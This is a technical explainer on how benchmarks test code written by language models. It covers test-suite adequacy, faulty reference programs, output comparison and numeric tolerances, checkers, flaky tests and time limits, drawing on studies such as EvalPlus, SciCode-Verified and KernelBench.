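The first line of the body already computes the right answer. The second converts it to a set, which is unnecessary because the duplicates are already gone, and which loses the order. Python does not guarantee the order of a set's elements, but small whole numbers often come out sorted, and on HumanEval's tests they always did. For the lists [4, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2, 4], for example, the program correctly returned [2, 3, 4]. EvalPlus produced a test in which both lists were [6, 8, 1]. The right answer is [1, 6, 8], but in the standard version of Python the program returns [8, 1, 6].

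Liu and colleagues also found that the extra tests changed the ranking of some models. This table shows the scores when each model wrote one program per task, always choosing the most probable next piece of text:

| Model | Original tests | With the EvalPlus tests |
|---|---|---|
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Phind-CodeLlama went from last to first, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama moved ahead of ChatGPT. The evidence for these changes in rank is much weaker than the evidence for the fall in scores. WizardCoder-CodeLlama leads ChatGPT by only two tasks on the new tests. Liu and colleagues also sampled programs at random and averaged the results, and the three models then ranked in the same order on both sets of tests, with Phind-CodeLlama first and WizardCoder-CodeLlama last.

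Current models solve nearly all of HumanEval's tasks, so it no longer distinguishes between them. GPT-5.5 also solved nearly all of VeriContest's problems, which are considerably harder. EvalPlus is now useful mainly for its method and its evidence of how many wrong programs a small hand-written test suite can miss.

### How to judge a suite

Adding tests may not improve a suite, because new inputs that resemble the old ones will miss the same faults. Evaluators use four main measures to judge whether a suite is good enough.

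*Branch coverage* is the share of a program's branches that the tests run, where a branch is one possible outcome of a decision such as an `if`. Measuring it doesn't require examples of wrong programs, and it shows which parts of the code no test has reached. But a suite can run every branch and still miss a fault, as the test with 2024 does in the faulty leap-year function.

*Mutation testing* measures the share of mutants that the tests *kill*, meaning that the mutant gives the wrong output on at least one test. Changing `year % 400 == 0` to `year % 400 != 0` in the reference function gives a mutant that the inputs 1900 and 2000 each kill, but 2023 and 2024 do not. A tool can produce mutants automatically from any correct program. Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. For example, changing `year % 100 != 0` to `year % 100 > 0` makes no difference, because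 in Python the remainder after dividing by 100 is never negative.

If evaluators have programs known to be correct or incorrect, they can measure how many of the incorrect ones the test suite rejects and how many of the correct ones it accepts. They need both figures because a suite that rejects every program would score perfectly on the first.

Liu and colleagues compared three of these measures by using each one to shrink the EvalPlus suite. They recorded which branches each test ran, which mutants it killed and which wrong programs it rejected. Then, for each measure, they looked for a small set of tests that achieved as much as the full suite. The wrong programs were samples from language models. To score GPT-4, they used only samples from other models, because an evaluator would not have a new model's mistakes in advance.

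| Test suite | Mean tests per task | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original HumanEval | 9.6 | 88.4% |
| Chosen for branch coverage | 11.3 | 86.0% |
| Chosen to kill mutants | 11.4 | 82.9% |
| Chosen to reject wrong samples | 13.8 | 78.7% |
| Chosen for all three | 16.1 | 78.0% |
| Full EvalPlus suite | 764.1 | 76.2% |

All the reduced suites include the original tests. The suite chosen for coverage added fewer than two tests per task, presumably because the original tests already ran most of the branches. It found only about a fifth of the wrong GPT-4 programs that the full suite found, while the suite chosen with real wrong samples found about four fifths. The suite chosen with mutants fell between the two. Each mutant contains one small fault, whereas language models also make larger mistakes, such as misunderstanding the task.

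A test suite chosen to reject known mistakes may be worse at catching new ones. The suite chosen with wrong samples accepted four programs from GPT-4, the strongest model in the study, that the full suite rejected. StarCoder, a much weaker model, scored 29.3% on both suites. The difference for GPT-4 is small, but it would probably grow as models improve and their mistakes become less like the wrong samples used to choose the suite.

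Recent work on contest problems measures test quality using programs labelled correct or incorrect, which are plentiful because contest sites record which submissions passed. Wang and colleagues checked their new tests on 1.72 million submissions and found them clearly more accurate than the original CodeContests tests, especially at accepting correct programs. With the new tests, about twice as many problems met the same minimum standards for accepting correct programs and rejecting wrong ones.

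He et al. built HardTests, a dataset of 26,600 problems. They could check whether a model's program was correct by submitting it to the website the problem came from, which runs it on hidden tests. On average, their tests improved precision, the share of passing programs that are correct, by about 11 percentage points over existing tests. Recall, the share of correct programs that pass, rose by a similar amount. The gain in precision would differ for a model that wrote more or fewer correct programs.

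### How many tests are enough

The sampling formula gives the number of random tests needed to find a fault of a given size. Luo and colleagues look at the question from the other end, starting with a collection of wrong programs and asking how many tests it takes to tell their faults apart. They put the results in a matrix with a row for each wrong program and a column for each test. An entry is 1 if the program fails the test and 0 if it passes. Here is their example:

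| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Program B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Program D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Programs B and C fail the same tests, so the matrix has three different patterns of failure. The column for test 3 is the sum of the columns for tests 1 and 2, so the results of those two tests determine the result of test 3. The columns for tests 1, 2 and 4 are not related in this way. The *rank* of a matrix is the largest number of columns that are independent in this sense, which here is 3.

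If the rank is $R$, then $R$ tests from the matrix are enough to reject every wrong program in it, provided that each program fails at least one test. These tests can be any $R$ independent columns, because every other column is a weighted sum of them. A program that passed all $R$ tests would have zeros in those columns, so it would have zeros everywhere and pass the whole suite. By the same argument, two programs with the same results on these $R$ tests have the same results on every test.

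The rank is only an upper limit on the number of tests needed. Execution accuracy may need fewer, because the tests have to reject wrong programs but don't have to tell them apart. In the example, tests 3 and 4 together reject all four programs. Luo and colleagues describe test 3 as redundant because it adds no information to tests 1 and 2, but it rejects three of the four programs by itself.

As with adequate test sets, the guarantee covers only the listed wrong programs, here those in the matrix. It also covers only the tests in the matrix, and $R$ tests from a new generator may be much worse than $R$ tests chosen from the contest's own suite. The rank was below 20 for most of the problems that Luo and colleagues studied, but close to 30 for some.

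They used the matrix to build TC-Bench, a benchmark for test generators with 877 problems and 9,347 wrong programs. For each problem, they selected a number of wrong programs equal to the matrix's rank, choosing ones whose failures overlap as little as possible. They measured the overlap between two programs as the number of tests that both fail, divided by the number that at least one fails. For programs A and B above, this is 1/3.

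The selection greatly affects the results. Most wrong contest submissions contain common mistakes that almost any test will catch. On a sample of 100 problems, one test-generation method rejected nearly all the wrong programs that Luo and colleagues had collected, but only a little over half of the selected ones. A high rejection rate is therefore weak evidence that the tests are good unless the wrong programs are varied and hard to catch.

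On the full benchmark, the best combination of model and method was Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, with the method of He and colleagues, which rejected 62.96% of the wrong programs. When the same model wrote the inputs and expected outputs itself, its tests rejected 23.69%. Some of that gap comes from wrong expected outputs, because Luo and colleagues discarded any test that a correct program failed.

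Luo and colleagues generated from one to five times as many tests as the rank and found that adding more tests of the same kind helped less and less. Doubling the number gave the largest gain, and the improvement was usually small after three times the rank. The methods almost always kept the same order, so using a better method helped more than generating more tests with a worse one.

### Cleaning up generated tests

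When a new test rejects a program previously thought correct, the program may have a fault that the old tests missed. Alternatively, the input may be invalid or so large that correct programs run out of time, or the problem may have more than one right answer. Running more programs does not always show which reason applies.

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, had to deal with this when they rebuilt CodeContests as a dataset called DMC-Optim. They wanted to train models to write fast programs, so they generated one set of tests for correctness and another, with larger inputs, for speed. The correctness tests went through these steps:

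1. They reran the human-written Python programs on the original tests and removed any supposedly correct program that failed.
2. A language model read the problem and one correct program and wrote an input generator. They repeated this ten times per problem and took 15 inputs from each generator.
3. They ran up to ten correct programs on the inputs. They kept a set of 15 only if at least two programs gave identical outputs on all of them.
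4. They removed a new test if more than 20% of the correct programs timed out on it, or if more than 40% crashed or gave a different answer. Limits on how many tests they could remove from a problem stopped them from discarding most of a suite.
5. They removed programs whose labels no longer fitted the results, such as a supposedly correct program that failed one of the remaining tests.
6. They dropped the whole problem if it had fewer than five correct programs left, had lost more than 25% of them, or still accepted at least 5% of the wrong programs.

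Chambon and colleagues checked the new tests, before any filtering, on a random sample of 300 problems, 257 of which had usable new tests. The average share of wrong programs that passed fell from 8.27% to 2.11%. (The AlphaCode figures give the share of passing programs that were wrong, so they are not comparable with these.) The average share of correct programs that passed also fell, from 99.99% to 89.98%, so the unfiltered tests would have rejected about one in ten of the programs labelled correct.

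The causes varied widely among some of the problems examined by hand. In one problem, 32.91% of the wrong programs had passed the original tests, but none passed the new ones. The new tests accepted 98.28% of the programs labelled correct. The three they rejected had real faults, so the tests also exposed mistakes in the labels.

In another problem, the share of wrong programs that passed fell from 27.59% to zero. But only 12 of the 25 correct programs (48%) passed the new tests, because one of the generated inputs broke the rules of the problem. An evaluator who looked only at the wrong programs would have seen no difference between the two suites.

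On a third problem, the new tests rejected about 7% of the supposedly correct programs. The share of wrong programs that passed was already zero and did not change. Chambon and colleagues checked whether another invalid input was the cause, and found that the test was valid and the rejected programs had faults. Discarding every test that a supposedly correct program failed would have removed this valid test.

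They chose their thresholds as a compromise after studying cases like these. Strict filtering leaves cleaner labels but can make the dataset easier. The problems with the most disputed results are often those where the details matter most, and removing all of them may leave mainly problems that the original tests already handled well. The filters for correctness tests reduced the dataset from 3,928 problems to 3,061.

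Filtering cannot help when the generator produces nothing usable. This happened in 10 of the 50 problems that Chambon and colleagues studied closely. In four of those, the original tests accepted more than 5% of the wrong programs, with a worst case of 61%. With no new tests to add, they could only remove the problems.

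## Obtaining expected outputs and comparing them

Once evaluators have valid inputs, they need the correct output for each one and a rule for deciding whether the predicted program's output matches it. A mistake in either can cause a correct program to fail or a wrong one to pass.

### Faulty reference programs

When the harness gets its expected outputs by running a reference program, any fault in that program carries over into the standard used for scoring. Liu and colleagues compared the outputs of HumanEval's original references with those of their rewritten versions for EvalPlus and found faults in 18 of the 164 originals (11%). Five did not handle edge cases such as an empty list, ten had errors in their logic, and three were too slow on inputs of reasonable size.

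One of the logic errors was in a function that checks whether a date is valid. In slightly simplified form, this part is meant to reject impossible days in the months that have 30 days:

```python
short_months = [4, 6, 9, 11]
if month in short_months and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
```

In Python, `and` binds more tightly than `or`, so the condition means this:

```python
(month in short_months and day < 1) or day > 30
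```

For 31 December 1999, the part in brackets is False because the month is 12. But 31 is greater than 30, so the whole condition is True and the function rejects the date, as it does the 31st of every month. Putting brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` fixes the mistake. The function's line for months with 31 days lacks the same brackets.

None of HumanEval's own tests exposed this fault, so it did not affect scores while evaluators used only those tests. EvalPlus generated an input that does expose it, 12-31-1999. If the original reference had supplied the expected output for that date, the harness would have failed every correct program on it and passed any program with the same mistake.

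The easiest check is to run each reference on its own tests. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) leaves out two of the 542 problems in the extended versions of HumanEval and MBPP because their references failed. The audit behind *CodeAssay* (2026), another code benchmark, found seven references that failed or contradicted their tests. This check is useless if the reference also produced the expected outputs, since its outputs will match them even when they are wrong.

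Errors are harder to spot in scientific code. Hu, Deng and colleagues (*SciCode-Verified*, 2026) reviewed the 65 test problems of SciCode, a benchmark of research-level programming tasks with stored numerical answers. They found 263 defects, 192 of which caused the benchmark to reject correct programs. They classed 33 defects as wrong reference answers, though a few of these were in formulas given in the task description. One physics formula had −2 instead of +2. Finding most of the 192 required knowledge of the physics or mathematics involved.

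Twelve models scored between 45% and 60% on individual steps of the original benchmark, and between 84% and 98% on the corrected version. The corrected tests explain only part of this increase. When Hu and colleagues rescored GPT-5.5's original programs with the corrected tests, the number of steps solved rose from 160 to 200 out of 287. New programs that the model wrote from the corrected descriptions solved 273.

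### Several references that must agree

Evaluators can also run several reference programs and compare their outputs. Liang and colleagues require at least five references per task. They remove identical programs and check the rest against the official examples. If any reference crashes, times out or gives a different answer on a new input, they discard the input. Otherwise, the shared answer becomes the expected output.

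References can agree on a wrong output because people tend to make the same mistakes. If five references each had a 10% chance of being wrong on an input, all five would be wrong only once in 100,000 inputs if their errors were independent, but shared mistakes make this more likely. For example, five programmers who think that every fourth year is a leap year will write five different programs that all return True for 1900, so removing identical programs doesn't solve the problem. References from a contest site have also passed the same hidden tests, so they may share any fault that those tests miss. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement doesn't prove an output is correct.

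Discarding disputed inputs may also remove useful tests, because an input on which one reference fails may be the one that exposes a common fault. A person can instead work out the right answer from the task description. Comparing the two date functions showed only that one of them was wrong, and somebody still had to check that December has 31 days to tell which one.

### Exact text and parsed values

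The strictest comparison rule requires the program's printed output to be identical to the stored answer. It rejects `0.50` if the stored answer is `0.5`, and it rejects a correct answer followed by an extra blank line. It accepts few wrong outputs, though it does not distinguish the number 7 from the string "7" if both print the same way.

Most harnesses are a little more lenient. Liang and colleagues ignore differences in line endings and remove whitespace from the ends of lines and from the start and end of the output. In CodeContests+, Wang and colleagues provide ready-made comparison programs. One compares the full text, another ignores spacing between words, and others compare integers or accept "yes" and "no" in any capitalization. Ignoring spacing is usually harmless, but if the task is to print a triangle of asterisks, a misaligned triangle would also pass.

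A harness can instead parse the text into values before comparing, so that `007` and `7` count as the same integer. If the program is a function, the harness already has values and can compare them with `==`. In Python, `1 == True` is true, so a leap-year function that returns 1 instead of True will pass. But `[1, 2] == (1, 2)` is false, so a function that returns a list will fail if the reference returns a tuple, even if the task allows either.

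Some types of value need their own comparison. *Execution-Based Evaluation for Open-Domain Code Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduces ODEX, a set of 945 tasks based on questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. The tasks use 79 software libraries, including NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers. In NumPy, `==` compares two arrays item by item and returns another array. An assertion requires a single true or false, so it stops with an error. The ODEX tests use `np.array_equal` instead.

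### Numeric tolerances

Computers store most fractions only approximately and round the result of each calculation. In Python, `0.1 + 0.2` gives 0.30000000000000004, so an exact comparison with 0.3 fails. The order of the calculation also matters, since `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001 while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Two correct programs can therefore give slightly different answers.

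To allow for this, the harness accepts an output $a$ for an expected value $b$ if

$$|a-b| \le \text{atol} + \text{rtol}\cdot|b|$$

Here atol is the *absolute tolerance*, a fixed allowance. The *relative tolerance*, rtol, is an allowance in proportion to the expected value. Using only one of them causes errors, as this table shows:

| Expected | Output | Should it pass? | atol = 0.01 only | rtol = 1% only | atol = 10⁻⁹ and rtol = 1% |
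|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0000025 | 0 | no | passes | fails | fails |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000.5 | yes | fails | passes | passes |
| 0 | 10⁻¹⁶ | yes | passes | fails | passes |

The first row comes from KernelBench, a benchmark whose tasks are to write GPU kernels, small programs that perform one operation on a graphics processor. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, examined its task for softmax, which turns each row of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. Each row has 393,216 numbers, so the right answers average about 0.0000025. At the precision they used, KernelBench sets both tolerances to 0.01. With answers this small, the relative tolerance is negligible and an output of all zeros passes.

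Two incorrect kernels written by models passed this test. One filled in only 0.3% of its output. The other applied softmax to blocks of 1,024 numbers instead of whole rows, so each row added up to 384. Its values averaged about 0.001, well within the tolerance. An all-zero output could pass four of the 60 tasks that Agarwal and colleagues checked.

They suggest measuring the error against the size of the whole expected output, for example by requiring the largest error to be less than 5% of the largest expected value. They also check known properties of the answer, such as whether each row of a softmax adds up to 1. Either check would have rejected both kernels.

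Choosing the size of the tolerance is hard even when the formula is sound. *MKEvolve* (2026) gives an example from attention, a central operation in language models. The harness rejected every correct output with an absolute tolerance of 0.001, but missed two of five bugs when the tolerance was 0.01.

Shi (2026), in *Beyond atol and rtol*, found that tolerance checks on widely used kernel libraries rejected correct outputs and accepted wrong ones. The default tolerances of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, rejected 24% of correct runs of kernels from the Liger library. Often the reference was less accurate than the kernel. In one case the kernel returned 0.00146484 and the reference returned 0.0018158, but a more precise calculation gave 0.00146491. In another library, a test with absolute and relative tolerances of 0.5 had missed a bug that corrupted the output.

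The right tolerance also depends on the input. For one operation, the smallest tolerance that accepted every correct run was 0.00625 on ordinary inputs and 0.125 on rows of numbers very close to zero. A tolerance wide enough for the near-zero rows will miss many faults on ordinary inputs.

Shi therefore wrote a tool that calculates a separate tolerance for each number in the output, based on the input and on where the kernel may round. In the main tests, it rejected none of 33,960 correct runs on each of two types of graphics processor. On one of them, it rejected 116 of 124 mutants, while four fixed tolerances rejected between 59 and 83. To use the tool, someone has to write a reference that specifies each rounding step, and the tool's guarantee relies on assumptions about how rounding errors behave.

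MKEvolve's simpler method runs a correct program 20 times, measures its errors, and sets the tolerance somewhat above the largest. It does this for each stage of the calculation, so that later stages cannot hide an earlier mistake. The tolerances are reliable only if the inputs for those 20 runs are well chosen.

Tolerances can be too strict in ordinary code as well. Hu and colleagues found 13 such cases in SciCode. In one, the relative tolerance was 10⁻¹⁵, only about nine times the largest rounding error of a single double-precision operation.

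### Collections in any order

If a task asks for all the prime factors of a number without specifying an order, [2, 3, 5] and [5, 3, 2] are both right, so the harness can sort the program's output and the expected output before comparing them. But it must not do this if the order is part of the task. With sorting, the HumanEval program that returned [8, 1, 6] when the task asked for a sorted list would have passed.

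Turning the lists into sets also removes the order, but it loses repeated items, so [2, 2, 3] would match [2, 3]. A *multiset* comparison ignores order but counts repeats. (The same choice arises when comparing the rows that a database query returns.)

Sorting can also go wrong when combined with a tolerance. Suppose the expected points are (0.3, 1) and (0.3, 5), and rounding changes the first to (0.30000000000000004, 1). After sorting, that point comes second in the output but first in the expected list. The harness then compares 5 with 1 and rejects a correct answer. To avoid this, it has to search for a pairing in which every output point is within the tolerance of its expected point.

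### Checkers for tasks with many right answers

Some tasks have too many right answers to list. A task that asks for *n* items in an order that respects their dependencies can have as many as *n*! valid orders, or about 2.4 billion billion for 20 items. Wang and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the problems on Codeforces, a large contest site, have more than one right answer.

For these tasks the harness needs a checker. Here is one for the ordering task, where each pair in `pairs` means that the first item must come before the second:

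```python
def check_order(items, pairs, output):
    if sorted(output) != sorted(items):
        return False
    place = {item: i for i, item in enumerate(output)}
    return all(place[a] < place[b] for a, b in pairs)
```

A checker can accept invalid outputs or reject valid ones. Without its first test, this checker would accept an output that left out an item with no dependencies. If it also required independent items to be in alphabetical order, it would reject valid answers. *CodeHacker* has a language model look for both kinds of error by constructing outputs that the checker wrongly accepts or rejects.

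A checker does not always need a reference answer. In *Solvita* (2026), the model must write a checker that either tests the output against the rules of the task or solves the problem again by a slow but simple method. This protects the verdict from a faulty reference. But if the task asks for the shortest route, the checker must know the shortest possible length as well as confirm that the route exists, and on large inputs that length may have to come from a reference.

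*AutoCode* (2025) describes a way to choose between checkers. A language model writes 40 cases, each with a plausible output and the verdict it should receive. The model then writes three checkers, and the system keeps the one that agrees with the most verdicts. Because the same model writes the verdicts and the checkers, it may misread the task the same way in both.

Wang and colleagues test their checkers on the example answers from the problem statement, which every checker should accept. They found that checkers for tasks with many correct answers were more likely to reject correct answers than to accept wrong ones. One example may not reveal this error, because a checker may accept that answer but reject another correct one.

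Leaving out checkers does far more damage. In the original CodeContests, the tests for more than 4,000 problems rejected at least 90% of the correct programs, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a combination of invalid inputs and missing checkers. Liang and colleagues and *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* (2025) exclude problems that need a checker. This makes the verdicts more reliable but narrows the range of problems the score covers.

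Sometimes the task can specify one answer instead. The largest group of scientific defects in SciCode, with 77 defects, came from choices that the description left open. In one problem, programs could reasonably differ in the sign of some matrix entries, and the stored answer used one of the two conventions. Hu and colleagues added that convention to the description, though a checker that accepted both would also have worked.

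### Exceptions, changed arguments and other side effects

The expected result of a test can be an exception instead of a returned value. If the task says that a function should raise a `ValueError` for years before 1, the harness has to catch the exception and check its type but not its message, because the programmer chooses the wording. A matching type is still weak evidence, since an unrelated mistake can also raise a `ValueError`. If the task description doesn't mention years before 1, the input contract should exclude them. Recording every crash as "no output" is risky, because if the reference program crashes on an input, any program that also crashes there will match it.

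A similar problem arises with NaN ("not a number"), the result of undefined calculations such as infinity minus infinity. NaN is not equal to itself, so an ordinary comparison rejects a program that correctly returns it. The harness should accept NaN where the reference returns NaN and nowhere else. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists returning an ordinary number instead of NaN as an error under any tolerance.

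Functions can also change their arguments. Suppose the task is to reverse a list:

```python
def reverse_reference(items):
    items.reverse()
    return items

def reverse_predicted(items):
    return items
```

A wrong program can pass a test if it shares an input object with the reference. For example, a reference function might reverse a list in place and return it, while the predicted function returns its argument unchanged. If the harness runs the reference first and passes the same list to the predicted function, that function receives an already reversed list and returns it, so the outputs match. To prevent this, the harness must give each program its own copy of the input. If the task says that the function must not change its argument, the harness can also compare the argument before and after the run.

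The harness also has to check the right place for the answer. A Python function that prints its answer instead of returning it gives the empty value `None` and fails. A contest program that prints a debugging message along with the right answer fails too. These failures are false rejects unless the task description says where the answer should go. When the task is to write a file, the harness can run the program in an empty folder and then compare the resulting files with the expected ones.

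Some faults appear only when a function runs more than once. In Python, a function defined with `def add(item, items=[])` reuses the same default list, so items from one call can turn up in the next. A harness that starts a new process for each test will miss this fault if each test calls the function only once. Running all the tests in one process may expose the fault, but one test can then affect the result of another. Starting a new process is safer for most tests, with a separate test that calls the function twice.

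### When the same program gives different outputs

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails when the same code runs under the same conditions. *On the Flakiness of LLM-Generated Tests* (2026) counts a test as flaky if repeated runs include at least one pass and one failure. A flaky test can change a model's score even when the program hasn't changed.

| Cause | What can change | Usual remedy |
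|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | the values drawn | set the seed, or check a range or average |
| Hash order | the order of a Python set of strings | fix the hash seed, or ignore the order |
| Clock | today's date, or a person's age | supply a fixed date |
| Network | the reply from a website | supply a stored reply |
| Library versions | numerical results and available functions | install the recorded versions |
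| Parallelism | the order in which results arrive | use one thread, or ignore the order |
| Floating-point order | the last digits of a sum | use a tolerance |

ODEX was an early user of several of these remedies. When a task involves sending a request to a website, the harness supplies a stand-in that always reports success. One task asks for ten random whole numbers from 3 to 5, and the test checks that every number is in that range. The test accepts correct programs whatever numbers they draw, but it also accepts a program that always returns ten 3s.

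Setting a random seed makes a program draw the same random numbers each time it runs. Agarwal and colleagues had to set one because some of their tasks began by filling a neural network with random numbers. They once forgot to reset the seed between the reference and predicted programs, and three correct programs appeared to have errors of 140%.

Using the same seed does not make the outputs of two correct programs match if they use their random numbers in a different order. Hu and colleagues found 22 defects in SciCode where the grading depended on particular random numbers. For a task that estimated the energy of a helium atom by random simulation, they replaced the stored result with a check that the average was close to the known value. The limits for such a check must be wide enough that correct programs almost always pass. If a task has 20 tests and a correct program independently fails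 each one 1% of the time, it will fail the task about 18% of the time.

Fixing the hash seed can hide a mistake. If a program relies on the order of a set and happens to get the right answer with that seed, it will pass every time. Running it with several seeds makes the fault easier to find.

A program's output can depend on its library versions. Hu and colleagues ran the unchanged reference code for five SciCode steps with newer software and got different values from the stored ones. They now test every program with both a 2024 and a 2025 set of libraries and accept it if it passes with either. This added seven to nine solved steps for each of four models, compared with using only the 2024 set. Most of these steps were in a single problem whose shared code needed a plotting library missing from the 2024 set.

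Reading the test code is often not enough to find the cause. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined 86 flaky tests of complete applications. The code and the log of the test run together revealed the cause for only 42% of them, and the rest needed more evidence from running the tests. Evaluators therefore need a routine like this:

1. Fix whatever can be fixed, including library versions, seeds, dates and replies from the network.
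2. Run the reference many times on every test, in the same harness that will score the models.
3. If its correct outputs vary, change the comparison rule to allow for this.
4. If that would let too many wrong programs through, drop the test.
5. Repeat the check after any change to the software or the machines.

As with random test inputs, it takes about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 100 runs. Using the real harness also exposes mistakes in the harness itself. Running a program they knew to be correct through the whole process caught four of the ten measurement errors that Agarwal and colleagues found in their own work. Even with these problems fixed, a program's running time varies, which can affect the verdict when there is a time limit.

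## Setting time limits for programs that may never stop

A generated program may contain an endless loop, so the harness stops any run that exceeds a *time limit* and records a *timeout*. A timeout shows only that the program did not finish within the limit. The program might have finished a second later or run forever, and because the halting problem is undecidable, no general method can tell which. A busy machine can also cause timeouts, so the choice of limit and machine can change a model's score.

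### Two functions that time out

Here are two more ways to write the leap-year function:

```python
def leap_loop(year):
    n = year
    while n != 0:
        n = n - 4
    return year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0

def remainder(n, d):
    while n >= d:
        n = n - d
    return n

def leap_slow(year):
    return remainder(year, 4) == 0 and (
        remainder(year, 100) != 0 or remainder(year, 400) == 0)
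```

The function `leap_loop` checks for divisibility by 4 by subtracting 4 until it reaches exactly zero. For 2024 this takes 506 steps, and the function returns the right answer. For 2023 the value goes from 3 to −1 and keeps falling forever.

The function `leap_slow` stops subtracting once the number is smaller than the divisor, so it always finishes, and it returns the right answer for every year from 1 onwards. But for the year 1,000,000,000,000 it needs about 262 billion subtractions, which take nearly three hours at 25 million a second.

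With a limit of 10 seconds, the harness records a timeout for `leap_loop` on 2023 and for `leap_slow` on the year one trillion. A limit of four hours would let `leap_slow` finish, but it would not show whether `leap_loop` ever ends, because a program that needs five hours would also time out. A person can see from the code that `leap_loop` never ends on 2023, but the harness only measures how long it runs.

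Whether `leap_slow` should fail depends on the task. If the input contract allows only years up to 9999, the function finishes every test in a fraction of a millisecond. In a programming contest, the problem statement usually sets a time limit and a maximum input size, so a program that is too slow has not solved the problem. Many other tasks have no speed requirement, and failing a correct program on those tasks because it timed out is a false reject. *PROBE* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), a benchmark covering five programming languages, is not meant to measure speed, but it sets time limits because endless loops and extremely inefficient programs could otherwise stall the whole evaluation.

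### What timeouts hide

A program stopped by a time limit may have gone on to give a wrong answer or run out of memory. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by rerunning the stopped programs with 100 times as much time.

The programs came from 18 versions of a language model with 32 billion parameters, some of them trained under looser tests. Six versions only reasoned before answering, six could also run Python code, and six worked in a terminal. Zheng and colleagues tested them on hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, and picked out the programs that had exceeded a limit on time or memory. This table shows what happened to the programs from the three versions trained on the full set of tests:

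| Result with 100 times the time | Reasoning only (104 programs) | With Python (89) | With a terminal (69) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 34.6% | 36.0% | 27.5% |
| Gave a wrong answer | 2.9% | 11.2% | 5.8% |
| Ran out of memory | 8.7% | 10.1% | 13.0% |
| Timed out again | 49.0% | 41.6% | 52.2% |
| Other | 4.8% | 1.1% | 1.4% |

Across all 18 versions, 16% to 40% of the programs passed every test, and 5% to 14% ran out of memory. An ordinary evaluation can easily miss the memory failures, because a program that builds an enormous lookup table may reach the time limit before it fills the memory, and the harness then records only a timeout.

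About half of the programs still timed out at 100 times the limit. Some may contain endless loops, and others may just be very slow. For example, `leap_slow` needs about 1,050 times a 10-second limit when its input is the year one trillion, so it would have timed out again.

For the programs that timed out again, ran out of memory or failed in some other way, Zheng and colleagues asked another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether the code was correct but slow or contained a bug. They asked several times, took the majority answer, and reviewed disagreements by hand. Using these judgements and the wrong answers from the longer runs, they reclassified 5% to 32% of the original resource-limit failures as correctness failures. The model's judgements are weaker evidence than the runs, since a model can miss a bug or report one that isn't there.

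None of this changed the models' scores, because a program that is too slow for a contest problem fails even if its output is correct. On a benchmark with no speed requirement, the 16% to 40% that passed with more time would have been false rejects.

The order of the tests also affects the recorded cause of failure. Zheng and colleagues ran the tests from the smallest input to the largest and stopped at the first failure, so a program that timed out on a medium input and would have given a wrong answer on a large one counted as a resource-limit failure. If the tests had run from largest to smallest, it would have counted as wrong.

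### Fixed limits

The simplest rule is to give every test the same limit. The remote service that Chambon and colleagues used for DMC-Optim, their dataset for training models to write fast programs, stops each test after 10 seconds or if it needs more than 1 GB of memory. A fixed limit is easy to report and reproduce, but 10 seconds is far more than a leap-year function needs and may be too little for a physics simulation. The same algorithm also usually takes much longer in Python than in C++.

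The exact limit matters little if few programs finish near it. Chambon and colleagues found that, across 297,711 test runs on LiveCodeBench, raising the limit from 2 to 10 seconds hardly changed the share of runs that exceeded it. Most programs finished quickly, and most of the rest needed more than 10 seconds. Their own speed tests use larger inputs, and running times there were spread more evenly, so changing the limit changed many more verdicts.

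Before choosing a time limit, evaluators can run the reference programs and a sample of generated programs on their own benchmark with a generous limit, and look for a range of times in which few runs finish. If there is no such range, they should report how the scores change with the limit, because any single score will depend heavily on it.

### Limits based on the reference

Instead of using one limit for everything, the harness can measure how long the reference program takes and allow a multiple of that. EvalPlus does this with a minimum added:

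$$T = \max(T_{\text{base}},\; k \cdot T_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $T_{\text{ref}}$ is the running time of the reference, $T_{\text{base}}$ is the shortest limit allowed, and $k$ is the multiple. By default, $T_{\text{base}}$ is 1 second and $k$ is 4. If the reference takes 2 seconds, the limit is 8 seconds. If it takes less than 0.25 seconds, four times its running time is below the minimum, so the limit is 1 second.

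Nogueira and colleagues set a separate limit for each problem and language. They run all the reference programs on all the tests, and the limit is three times the duration of the longest run. The next table compares the two rules for a problem with one reference and one test.

| Reference's running time | EvalPlus limit | PROBE limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.005 s | 1 s | 0.015 s |
| 0.1 s | 1 s | 0.3 s |
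| 0.25 s | 1 s | 0.75 s |
| 2 s | 8 s | 6 s |
| 20 s | 80 s | 60 s |

The rules differ only modestly for long runs, but a minimum limit matters a great deal for short ones, and PROBE's rule, as described in its paper, has none. Starting a program and passing it input takes time regardless of the algorithm. Chambon and colleagues estimated a fixed delay of about 53 milliseconds when they compared stored timings with new ones from their remote service. A delay of that size would alone exceed a 15-millisecond limit, but it hardly matters with a 1-second limit.

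PROBE's limits may be more generous than the table suggests. The benchmark has at least three reference programs per problem and language, and the slowest of them sets the limit. If the longest runs of three references take 0.1, 0.4 and 2 seconds, every program gets 6 seconds on every test. A correct program is therefore less likely to fail because it uses a slower method than one particular reference, but a single badly written reference can raise the limit for every program.

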